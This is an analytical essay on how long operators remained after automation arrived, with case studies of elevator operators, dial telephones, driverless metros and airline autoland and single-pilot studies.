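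Henn's elevator of 1900 did exist, but its operating domain was a house or a small apartment building. Gray lists eight steps for riding in one: press the call button, open the doors, step in, close the doors, press a floor button, open the doors on arrival, step out and close them again. A passenger who forgot the last step left the car stuck, and an 1895 patent included an alarm that people waiting on other floors could sound at the landing with the open door. Nobody else could use the car until the passenger had finished, and it stopped level with the floor only at fairly low speeds. Such an elevator could hardly have handled the morning rush in an office tower.

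In the early 1920s, engineers developed automatic levelling, which allowed fast cars to stop exactly at the floor. Otis then introduced signal control, which *Otis Elevator Company*, a centenary account, dates to 1924. The operator now only pressed the floor buttons and worked the doors, and the car stopped by itself for passengers inside and on the landings. It could stop accurately from twice the speed possible by hand, which made taller buildings economical. Signal control automated much of the operator's work but probably created jobs for operators, because each new skyscraper needed a bank of cars with an operator in each.

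In 1925 the same Otis engineers applied for patents on a version without an operator, known as collective control. On one trip down, the new car could pick up people waiting on the eighth, fifth and third floors, whereas the older machine handled one call at a time. For large buildings, however, the engineers kept an operator, and Gray sees their reluctance to remove that person in the controls they provided. These included a switch for skipping floors when the car was full, one for running at half speed to adjust the interval between cars, and one for moving with the doors open in an emergency such as a fire.

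As a compromise, some busy buildings used elevators with dual control. An operator drove the car during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and switched it to passenger control the rest of the time. These elevators ran without an operator for most of the day, but most passengers probably still rode with one.

Doors were another obstacle. In the 1920s, motors opened the doors of cars with operators, but passengers in collective-control cars still had to work the doors by hand. Gray suggests that powered doors may have seemed unsafe with no operator present. Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates automatic doors to 1948, presumably meaning doors that could also close without an operator.

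The remaining problem was coordinating several cars. *Woolworth Building Elevators* describes how a dispatcher on the main-floor balcony of the New York building managed all the elevators from a board of lamps that showed where each car was. Otis's Autotronic system automated this job too. Otis's *Our history* dates the first installation to 1950, in the 11-storey Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on an Otis system in Evanston, Illinois, whose "electrical brain" made as many up trips as possible in the morning and concentrated on down trips at quitting time. Otis told the magazine that this made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time.

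| Step | Task it took over | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Push buttons, 1890s | Driving to a floor and stopping there | Passengers worked the doors and waited their turn |
| Automatic levelling, early 1920s | Lining up a fast car with the floor | Operators did the rest in busy buildings |
| Signal control, 1924 | Noticing calls and stopping for them | Operators pressed floor buttons and worked the doors |
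| Collective control, 1925 | Serving several callers in one trip with no operator | Passengers worked the doors, mostly in quieter buildings |
| Automatic doors, 1948 | Opening and closing the doors | Operators or dispatchers coordinated the cars |
| Group dispatching, 1950 | Spacing the cars and adapting to rush hours | Passengers pressed the buttons |

Some small judgements took longer to automate. An operator could see when the car was full and skip the next floor. In *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, Gray describes a 1953 patent application for a floor made of springy panels that detected how much of the floor people were standing on. The inventor thought weight sensors were bad at telling when a car was full because passengers' weights vary so much. Otis later ran an advertisement in *The Hong Kong & Far East Builder* for doors that sensed a passenger and reversed without touching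 them.

### Wages, new buildings and nervous riders

Owners had a financial reason to remove operators long before 1950. In 1927 an Otis representative told building managers that two elevators in service day and night needed four operators, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. High wages alone cannot explain when operators were removed, because office owners went on paying them until they had a machine that could handle the traffic.

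Operatorless elevators cost little extra once building owners could buy them. *Time* put the extra cost of the Evanston system at 2½% of the price of a regular installation. If a regular installation cost $40,000 per car (an invented figure), the extra cost would be $1,000, or half a year's wages for one car's operators even at 1927 rates.

The 2½% applied to new installations, though. The owner of an old building had to replace controls and perhaps doors that still worked, so self-service probably spread first through new buildings. Some cities had few of these for a long time. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) describes the California Company Building in New Orleans, which opened a few months after the one in Dallas with self-service elevators designed to save staffing costs. The building began a boom in office construction there after a lull of two decades. If other cities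 had a similar lull during the Depression and the war, Otis would have had few new towers in which to try a better elevator, even if it had finished one sooner.

Riders did fear automatic elevators, but the best evidence of this comes from after 1950. In *Talking Elevators*, Gray quotes a 1954 New Yorker article which said that most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, but that owners would keep operators in them until tenants were brave enough to push the buttons. That summer Westinghouse installed a recorded voice in one of the ten automatic elevators of a new Manhattan office building. It asked passengers to press a floor button and told them what to do if they had pressed the emergency button. Otis introduced its own version in 1955. The New Yorker expected owners to silence the voices once people got used to riding alone. Fear therefore kept some operators in place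 for a few years after a suitable machine existed, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that fear delayed automatic elevators by fifty years.

Elevator operators had evidently also been a kind of guard, because a different fear appeared once they were gone. A November 1963 news report, reproduced by Realtime 1960s (1963), described young women who would not board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were in it. Some newer buildings had installed television cameras.

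Not everyone at Otis expected elevators to lose their operators, even in 1950, the year the Dallas building opened with operatorless cars. That May, Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at the company, applied for a patent on a system that would move operators to a console on the ground floor. They would watch each car by television, ask passengers for their floor and press the button for them. Shirley had worked on elevator installations for more than thirty years and considered cars without operators impractical in busy offices.

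### The strike and the census

Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, dates the strike that disrupted Manhattan to September 1945. If the strike had ended the job, the number of operators should have dropped soon afterwards. The national counts below are from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*.

| Year | Elevator operators |
|---|---|
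| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The 1950 count is the highest (94,000 under the classification used from 1960), and the steepest fall came in the 1960s. A brief dip after the strike might not show up in censuses taken ten years apart, but the end of the occupation would.

New York's operators had also gone on strike earlier, in 1934, when they stopped work in roughly 250 buildings and won, as *Skyscraper Strike Ends* (1934) reported. A 1943 strike made thousands of people climb the stairs in the 12 buildings of Radio City, according to Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943). Owners had no machine suited to those buildings then, so the earlier strikes do not prove that a strike could never matter. The 1945 strike may have encouraged owners to buy the new system once it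 was available, and may even have led Otis's engineers to work faster. But the early installations were in Dallas, New Orleans and Evanston, where owners had more reason to worry about their own wage bills than about a strike in Manhattan.

The number of elevator operators in New York eventually fell quickly. Thomas Shortman, the president of their union, said in 1963 that it had dropped from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. If the national count fell steadily between censuses, that drop would account for most of the national loss over the same period. Either New York lost operators much faster than other cities, or the union and the census counted different people.

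On the same assumption, the national count of operators fell to half its 1950 level in about 1967. The removal lag is nearly 70 years from the house elevator of 1898, a little over 40 from collective control, and about 17 from the Dallas system. The shortest lag is the best estimate for office towers, since no earlier system could handle their traffic. The longer ones mostly measure how long engineers took to move from an easy operating domain to a hard one. All three rely on counts of operators because the census did not count elevators. If builders added many automatic elevators in the 1950s, most elevators may have been running without operators well before 1967.

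### One occupation in 271

The complete disappearance of the elevator operator's job was very unusual. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census by 2010. The census folds shrinking occupations into broader categories, so Bessen used a mapping from the 1950 categories to later ones and checked every occupation that had been renamed or merged. Many had disappeared, some because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and some because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Elevator operators were the only occupation whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation.

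In other occupations, machines took over some tasks and people kept the rest, and employment did not always fall. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities.

Bessen's count of one case depends on how he classifies causes. He does not treat the airline ticket kiosk as automation, because it moves work from the ticket agent to the traveller. By that standard, the elevator is partly self-service, since passengers now press the buttons that operators used to press. The count might drop to zero under a stricter classification or include telegraph operators under a looser one.

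Most of the 271 occupations never had a machine that could do the whole job, so Bessen's rate of one in 271, about 0.4%, does not show how long operators last once such a machine exists. A forecaster needs the rate among occupations that did have one, and Bessen did not count those.

Relying on the elevator alone creates the opposite error, since it stands out only because its operators disappeared. It can show how a removal unfolds, but not how likely one is. Bessen's sixty-year window also favours short lags, because a disappearance that takes a century after a capable machine arrives would not fit within it.

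Counting whole occupations also misses machines that lost their operators while the occupation survived. Telephone exchanges are the clearest example.

### Dial telephones

A caller on an early telephone spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical replacement in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In a later version, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete the circuit.

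Some small independent companies adopted the system, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry through its Bell companies, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that dial had reached 32% of the Bell system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and that the last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, switched over in June 1978.

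Feigenbaum and Gross say this took nearly a century, which is true if measured from the invention to the last exchange. But a straight line between the 1930 and 1940 figures puts the halfway point in about 1936, 17 years after Norfolk. The match with the 17 years for office elevators is probably a coincidence, since one figure measures the spread of equipment and the other the loss of jobs.

AT&T's engineers had expected mechanical switching to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross find that mechanical switching cut the number of operators by nearly half in cities with up to 100,000 people. The remaining operators still handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. Nationally, the census counted 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930 and, after a dip in 1940, 375,000 in 1950. By 1970, when the Bell system was almost entirely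 on dial, there were 420,000. The network had grown enormously, and some operators ran private switchboards inside companies. Removal was fast when measured by local calls, even though the number of operator jobs more than doubled between 1920 and 1970.

The national total also does not show what happened to the women who were replaced. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that later cohorts of young women got other jobs, but that women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paying work or not working a decade later.

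### Why AT&T waited

AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and understood automatic switching, so the usual reasons for slow adoption do not apply. In the company's trials in the early 1900s, mechanical switching neither saved money nor improved service. AT&T did not recommend it to its subsidiaries until 1917, and then only for large cities. The Richmond Fed adds that Bell managers valued the flexibility and personal attention of human operators, and disliked making customers dial.

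Even with a good automatic switch, AT&T had to change other parts of its business to replace operators. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know the number. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter the name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters next to the numbers so that people could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

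Feigenbaum and Gross capture this in a model. Every activity in the firm, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the shared task of switching calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and having both manual or both automatic lowers it by a further β, because they fit together. If doing everything by hand with no such fit would cost 1, then the costs per activity are

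- everything manual: 1 − β
- only switching automated: 1 − α/2
- everything automated: 1 − α − β

In an invented example where α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the running cost is 0.80 with everything manual, 0.85 with only the switchboard automated and 0.50 with everything automated. A firm that automates only its switchboard is worse off, although automating everything would cut its running costs by more than a third. Automating everything also means paying for all the changes, which may not be worthwhile until the machines improve or the market grows.

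The model shows that a sensible firm could behave this way, but not how large β was at AT&T. Evidence on its size comes mostly from company records, with some support from the census. After a city switched to dial, its telephone companies employed fewer operators but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, as one would expect if they had to reorganise around the machine.

The slow spread after 1919 has more to do with town size. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and machines saved the most in the largest cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000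 residents when it finally switched.

AT&T's managers also blamed rising wages and a shortage of suitable women. Feigenbaum and Gross find little sign that the wider labour market mattered, because cities where more young women had jobs did not switch earlier. However, the share of working young women who were telephone operators did grow quickly before a city switched, so the shortage seems to have come largely from the company's own growth.

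Feigenbaum and Gross argue that monopoly does not explain why AT&T was slow to automate, because regulators let it earn a return on its capital, which rewarded buying machines, and because other countries took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither shows how fast competing companies would have moved. The comparison is also weakened because the date of a country's last manual exchange depends heavily on its most remote places. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed the change by leaving each company with fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Their evidence is an analogy with cement plants, which are less likely to upgrade their kilns when they have more competitors.

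## Driverless metros

AT&T had to change its telephones, directories and billing before an automatic switch could replace most of its operators. Metro companies similarly have to automate more than the driving before they can remove drivers. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves since 1968, but each still has an operator in the cab. The metro in Lille, France, opened in 1983 with no staff on its trains, mainly because its planners had also found other ways to do the rest of a driver's work.

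### The grades of automation

The railways' Grades of Automation (GoA) divide up the driver's job as follows.

| Grade | Equipment added | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Dealing with disruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | None | Driver | Driver | Driver | Street trams |
| GoA1 | Train protection | Driver | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| GoA2 | Automatic driving | Automatic | Driver | Driver | Victoria line |
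| GoA3 | Track supervision | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA4 | Automatic door control | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Lille |

The duties come from *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), and the equipment comes from *The partner you can trust to build your automated metro* (2023), a brochure by the engineering firm SYSTRA. Train protection applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or goes too fast, but the driver still drives. Automatic driving then takes over accelerating, holding a speed and stopping at the platform. Grade 3 adds track supervision because there is no longer anyone at the front window to notice a person or an object on the line.

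The last "automatic" in the table overstates the degree of automation. *Automated metros* (2026), a brochure from RATP Group, which runs the Paris metro, describes a grade 4 control centre that supervises all operations remotely. Staff there, and those they send out, handle much of what goes wrong.

Many metros reached grade 2 long ago and stayed there. Automatic driving with staff on board already covered 90% of the Paris network in 1979, but the city's first unattended line, line 14, was newly built and opened only in 1998.

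### Before the last person leaves

A grade 2 line already has train protection and automatic driving. To move to a higher grade, it needs a substitute for the driver watching the track at the platform. Most unattended lines have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing there. The others use sensors that detect people on the track and stop the trains. According to UITP, 77% of stations on unattended lines had platform doors in 2018, as did 87% of those built in the previous decade.

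A driverless metro also needs a way to recover from small faults. *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*, by Shinde and Marinov, gives examples of what drivers do now. When a passenger pulls an emergency handle for no good reason, the driver checks the train and resets the handle. When a door jams, the driver calls the maintenance team and fixes it. If the train is unattended, a controller has to see and talk to the passengers and restart the train remotely. If that fails, somebody has to be near enough to reach it.

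Passengers also need a way out. A train can stop safely almost anywhere, but passengers will eventually try to leave if it is stuck in a tunnel. UITP has collected its members' experience of "spontaneous evacuations", in which passengers leave an unattended train without help from staff. A line therefore needs a safe route along the track, and controllers need to know quickly when people are on the track so they can stop other trains and, where necessary, cut the power.

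### What staff still do on five lines

On the original Victoria line trains, coils near the front wheels picked up two sets of signals from the rails. One carried safety information continuously, and the train braked if it lost that signal. The other carried commands to start, stop or change speed. The operator worked the doors and pressed two buttons at once to leave the station. London replaced the line's trains and signalling around 2010 but kept operators in the cab, where they still work the doors and deal with emergencies.

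Lille's planners designed a driverless line from the start, with short trains and platform doors. Staff supervise the trains from a control centre and go out to stations and stuck trains. The line had never employed drivers, so there were none to retrain or bargain with.

On the Docklands Light Railway, the operator moved from the cab into the train. The attendant closes the doors, helps passengers and drives if equipment fails. ITS International's *Running empty* predicted that new signalling would bring the line up to grade 4, and in 2018 UITP listed it among the conversions confirmed for the following decade. Staff were still on board in 2024. The platforms have no screen doors, so even with better signalling somebody would still need to check that it is safe to leave.

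Paris removed the drivers from Line 1, its oldest and busiest metro line. RATP began a feasibility study in 2003 and had to renew all the signalling equipment, according to slides published by the Florence School of Regulation (2016). Crews worked at 13,500 sites, mostly at night, and the line became fully automatic in 2012 with no major interruption to traffic.

Line 4 followed in 2023, after seven years of work. RATP fitted more than a thousand platform doors in 29 stations. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by the group's international subsidiary, reports that trains with and without drivers shared the line from September 2022 to December 2023. Peak-hour service rose from 91% to 102% of the planned level, and nobody trespassed on the track in 2024. RATP has an interest in reporting good results because it sells such projects to other cities, but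 the conversion almost certainly worked.

On both Paris lines, people still supervise the trains from a control centre, help passengers in stations, maintain the equipment and respond to incidents. RATP Dev stresses that these teams are important, because an incident can escalate faster when passengers feel that nobody is looking after them.

### Why old lines rarely convert

A new line needs signalling, trains and platforms anyway, so its builders pay only the extra cost of making them suitable for unattended running. An old line already has all three, and they wear out at different times. Suppose a city's trains last 40 years and its signalling 30. If the signalling wears out when the trains are 20 years old, the city can remove the drivers now by scrapping or rebuilding trains with half their life left, or it can install signalling that works with drivers and keep them for now.

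RATP Dev finds that the need to renew trains or replace obsolete signalling usually triggers a conversion. Even then, conversion is slow. The Paris region's transport authority voted in 2022 to automate line 13. Metro Rail Today gives the planned steps as new trains in 2027, which drivers will operate manually at first, more platform screens in 2028 and full automation in 2032. Railway News' *Siemens Automates Paris Metro Line 13 with GoA4* also gives late 2032, while RATP Group promises only "by 2035". On these schedules, drivers will stay for at least ten years after the decision to remove them.

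Converting a metro to driverless running can be poor value for money when it does not coincide with renewal, as in London. Transport for London's business case for making the whole Underground driverless was leaked in 2020. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports a capital cost of over £7 billion, and a net cost of £5.6 billion after extra revenue and savings in running costs, so the project would have earned back only about a fifth of what it cost. In the business case, however, Transport for London considered driverless running reasonable value for money as part of a full upgrade of a line and its trains.

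The savings were small partly because London would still have needed a member of staff on every train, as The Independent reported. The Tube's builders did not provide escape routes, so someone has to lead passengers away from a stuck train. RATP Dev cites operating cost savings of 15% to 30% on fully automated lines, but a metro that pays an attendant on each train cannot expect to save as much.

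London could also get most of the benefits without removing drivers. Hawkins (2020), in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, summarises the business case: passengers would gain a lot from platform doors and from devices that fill the gap between train and platform, but the Underground could install these and keep its drivers. Most of the benefit of upgrading a line comes from ordinary automatic driving. The most transferable lesson from metros may be that the more of a job a company has already automated, the less it gains from the final step. On a metro, that step also requires new platforms and a new way to rescue passengers. Transport for London dropped its investigation in 2024, having found, according to Slashdot's *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains*, that the change would cost a great deal for very little benefit.

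A forecaster cannot assume that operators leave whenever equipment comes up for renewal. Jean Castex, then head of RATP, proposed also making lines 7 and 8 in Paris unattended, because they are long and busy, their trains are old and drivers are hard to recruit. But Railway News' *Alstom Secures GoA2 I-CBTC for Paris Metro Line 8* describes new signalling for line 8 that keeps a driver in the cab. If that equipment lasts 30 years, the next renewal will come in the second half of the century. Drivers could be removed sooner, since Urban Transport Magazine's *Global Metro Vehicle Market Trends 2026–2030* reports that European and North American cities are installing signalling that prepares their networks for later automation.

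Labour agreements also affect the timing. RATP Dev advises companies to involve staff early and to offer drivers a clear route into supervision, maintenance, customer service or retirement. In some places the company has to negotiate these changes with unions. Large networks can also transfer drivers to other lines, but each conversion leaves fewer lines that need them. The first Paris conversions were therefore probably easier than the last ones will be. A shortage of drivers gives companies a reason to convert sooner, as Castex's argument shows.

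Conversions may become more common. UITP noted that more than 140 metro lines from the 1970s and 1980s were reaching the age when major equipment needs replacing. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* describes several companies converting old lines, including Madrid's line 6. But in 2018, confirmed conversions made up less than 7% of the unattended length that UITP expected cities to add over the next decade. Those conversions covered under 200 km, or about 1% of the metro track where trains still carry staff.

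### How much of the world's metro is unattended

The published totals do not agree. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* and Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* both report a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, which found 1,686 km of GoA4 line in 2023, or 9% of all metro length. RATP Dev puts the total at over 2,300 km in 2026. These totals come from different sources, so the difference of more than 600 km may not all be line that opened in between.

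That conclusion is almost certainly wrong. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counts 2,279 km of unattended line at the end of 2023, which is 11% of a world network of 20,453 km, whereas 1,686 km would be only 8%. The smaller figure is closer to the 1,720 km (9% of 18,447 km) that UITP's yearly series appears to show for the end of 2021, so it is probably an older count that was given a later date.

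All three totals are for grade 4 lines, but they may not define a metro in the same way. UITP includes electric urban lines with their own right of way and trains of at least two cars that can carry 100 passengers. It leaves out suburban railways but includes monorails that meet these criteria. The two reports of the Roland Berger study do not give its definition, and RATP Dev does not state one. RATP Dev's regional figures for 2025 add up to about 2,375 km. Riyadh alone opened 176 km of unattended line from December 2024, which would take UITP's count above 2,450 km even if no other city opened any. The two counts must differ in definition, date or rounding, so a forecaster should not subtract one from the other to get a growth rate. Both are above the 2,200 km in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*.

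### New lines and the whole network

UITP's own series is a safer guide to growth. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, unattended length grew from 1,277 km to 2,279 km, while the whole network grew from 17,292 km to 20,453 km. Unattended lines therefore made up

(2,279 − 1,277) ÷ (20,453 − 17,292) = 1,002 ÷ 3,161 = 32%

of the added length (slightly less if one leaves out the conversion of Paris line 4). In the previous three years, according to UITP's *Automated metros*, their share was 10%.

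About a third of the metro length that cities build now is unattended, and that share has tripled. But 89% of the whole network still has a driver or attendant more than 40 years after the first unattended line, so the removal lag measured across the whole network has not ended.

Even 32% is lower than industry statements suggest. RATP Dev says driverless operation is increasingly the baseline choice for new lines. The gap is partly due to timing, since a line that opened in 2023 reflects decisions made many years earlier. Some of the new length is also extensions to lines that already had drivers. Driverless operation may be much more common among orders than among openings, so orders are more useful for forecasting what cities will choose next.

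The share of new lines can rise quickly without changing the whole network much. Suppose that cities keep adding about 1,000 km a year, as they did in 2021–23, and neither convert nor close any old lines. If a is the unattended share of new length, the unattended share of the network after t years is

(2,279 + 1,000 × a × t) ÷ (20,453 + 1,000 × t)

| Unattended share of new length | Share of network after 10 years | After 20 years |
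|---|---|---|
| One-third | 18% | 22% |
| Two-thirds | 29% | 39% |
| All | 40% | 55% |

If every new line opened unattended from 2024, half the network would be unattended after about 16 years. If the share of new lines that open unattended stayed at a third, the unattended share of the whole network would never exceed a third.

The forecast also depends on where cities are building metros. Asia-Pacific's metro network grew by 247% between 2010 and 2023, and the region now has 67% of the world's unattended metro length. North America's network grew by 9%, or 134 km, so even requiring every new line there to be unattended would leave nearly all of its drivers in place. RATP Group expects to run 16 metro lines in Paris in 2035, 37 years after the driverless line 14 opened, and 11 of them will still have drivers.

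The staffed network is still growing. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, the length of metro lines below grade 4 rose by about 2,160 km, more than twice the increase in unattended length.

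## Autoland and the airline cockpit

A metro train in trouble can stop in a tunnel and wait for staff, but an airliner has to stay in the air until it reaches a runway. Landing is one of the hardest things airline pilots do, yet engineers automated it surprisingly early. On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident touched down automatically at Heathrow with paying passengers aboard, but airliners still have two pilots more than sixty years later.

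### How an airliner lands itself

The instrument landing system uses two radio transmitters at the runway to mark out the approach path. The localiser sends out two overlapping beams, one slightly to each side of the runway's centreline, each carrying a different tone. If the aircraft receives both tones equally strongly, it is lined up. The glide slope transmitter does the same vertically, usually for a path that descends at 3 degrees. The autopilot steers to keep the tones balanced.

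Near the ground, the autopilot stops following the glide slope and relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. At about 50 feet it begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent. A simple flare rule is

descent rate = (height + c) ÷ τ

An aircraft flying at 140 knots down a 3-degree path sinks at about 3.8 metres a second. If the flare starts at 15 metres and the wheels should touch down at 0.6 metres a second, then τ is 15 ÷ (3.8 − 0.6) = 4.7 seconds, c is 0.6 × 4.7 = 2.8 metres, and the flare takes about nine seconds. Without c, the descent rate would fall towards zero just above the runway and the aircraft would float without landing.

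In a crosswind, the autopilot must also align the nose with the runway just before touchdown. During the rollout, it follows the localiser along the ground using the rudder and nosewheel while automatic brakes slow the aircraft. The Trident's 1965 system handled only the descent and flare, while the pilot kept the aircraft lined up. British authorities did not approve the Trident for landings in thick fog until 1972.

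An autopilot that fails at 50 feet leaves the pilot almost no time to react. A "fail-passive" system disconnects without upsetting the aircraft, so the pilot can take over or climb away. A "fail-operational" system can complete the landing after a fault. The Trident had three channels that compared their outputs, so two could outvote a faulty third. If each channel failed once in 10,000 landings, independently of the others, two would fail in the same landing about three times in 100 million.

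Regulators sort approaches by decision height, the lowest height at which the pilots may first see the runway, and by how far they must be able to see along it.

| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 m |
| IIIA | Under 100 feet, or none | 175 m |
| IIIB | Under 50 feet, or none | 50 m |
| IIIC | None | None |

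Pilots usually land by hand in category I, while category III landings normally need the autopilot. Category IIIC has been defined but not put into use, partly because pilots who landed in zero visibility would then have to find their way to the terminal.

Pilots commonly estimate, as a rule of thumb, that about 1% of landings are automatic. Autoland needs a suitably equipped runway and fairly light winds. Controllers also have to leave bigger gaps between aircraft, because a taxiing aircraft can distort the beams from nearby transmitters. In clear weather, landing by hand is simpler. Airlines bought autoland mainly to keep flying in fog, so it added landings that pilots could not have made by hand and gave airlines no reason to employ fewer pilots.

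Measured from 1965, the lag in removing airline pilots is at least 61 years, since they are still in the cockpit. But no airliner can yet fly a whole trip unattended, so strictly the lag has not begun. The 61 years show how long operators can stay after engineers automate one difficult part of their job, but they are weak evidence about how long pilots would stay once an airliner could fly a whole trip without them.

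### From five people to two

In the late 1940s, a long-distance airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The last three of these jobs have since disappeared.

| Job | What took it over | When it went |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | The pilots, with easier radios | During the 1950s |
| Navigator | Radio beacons over land, then inertial navigation over oceans | Gradually, up to the 1970s |
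| Flight engineer | Computers that monitor the aircraft's systems, and the pilots | From the early 1980s, as airlines replaced their aircraft |

The radio operator handled long-range transmissions and collected weather reports. According to BALPA, the British pilots' union, pilots took over all of this work. Navigators lasted longer because early electronic aids still needed an expert. The first versions of LORAN, which fixed an aircraft's position from distant radio stations, usually required a navigator on board, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation. An opinion piece in AeroSafety World (2009) says short-range radio beacons gradually replaced navigators on flights over land. Inertial navigation, which works out a position from the aircraft's own movements, later did the same on long-range flights. Before that, specialist navigators at the British airline BOAC trained the pilots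 who replaced them.

Flight engineers managed fuel, engines, electrical power and cabin pressure. Widebody airliners had at least three people in the cockpit until the early 1980s, according to Key.Aero. By then, microprocessors could monitor these systems and show the pilots what had gone wrong.

Unions contested this last removal, and *The third man* (Komons, 1987) dates the controversy from 1947 to 1981. The Boeing 737 appeared in the late 1960s with a three-person crew, partly because of the policy of the American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the union wanted another set of eyes and hands in case a pilot fell ill or the workload rose, and accepted a two-person crew only after rigorous testing.

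The dispute intensified over the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet designed for two pilots. An agreement with the union averted a walkout planned for 2 March 1981 and led to a presidential task force. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) held public hearings, met airlines, pilots and engineers, and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights. That July it concluded that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the decision a blow to ALPA, which wanted three-person cockpit crews in the jetliners then in production.

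The task force could settle the matter because airlines already had a long record of flying jets with two pilots, including the original DC-9 since 1965. Its decision did not remove engineers from older aircraft. BALPA dates the effective end of the job to 2002, 21 years after the ruling, when airlines cut costs following the attacks of 11 September 2001 by grounding the 747s that still needed three people in the cockpit.

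The removal of three cockpit jobs out of five does not show that the other two will follow, because whenever a job went, the remaining pilots took over whatever the machine could not do. With one pilot left, only the machine or someone on the ground can take over the second pilot's work, and once the last pilot is gone, nobody on board can take over anything.

### The European study of flying with one pilot

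European rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of two ways to relax this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft has only one pilot from take-off to landing.

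Manufacturers proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise to cut the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry three or four so they can take turns sleeping. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, asked whether this could be as safe as keeping two there throughout. They listed what a two-pilot crew does in normal flight and in emergencies, then worked out scenario by scenario what would change with only one pilot. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator and one in an A350 simulator.

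In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes. This included 15 minutes after waking when the pilot was not allowed to touch the controls or join in decisions, because people think poorly just after sleep. The autopilot had to stay on, and the flying pilot had to call the resting pilot back if a serious problem arose.

In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect this as well as a human colleague. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot might be unconscious for most of that time, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. Sudden depressurisation is worse still, because at 35,000 feet people have as little as 15 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

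The rate of pilot incapacitation depends on how it is defined. Total medical incapacitation happens less than once per million flight hours. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand hours, which is at least 2,000 times as often. But the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and many of these cases were probably just tiredness.

In the small A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot stretch, and several of the pilots flying thought they had briefly fallen asleep. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* reports a European Cockpit Association survey which found that three in four European pilots had experienced microsleep in the cockpit. Fatigue is therefore already a danger with two pilots, but a lone pilot who dozes off has nobody awake in the next seat.

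The flying pilots rated their workload as comfortable during quiet stretches. A complicated system failure could push it very high, although this varied a lot between crews. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a lone pilot's response.

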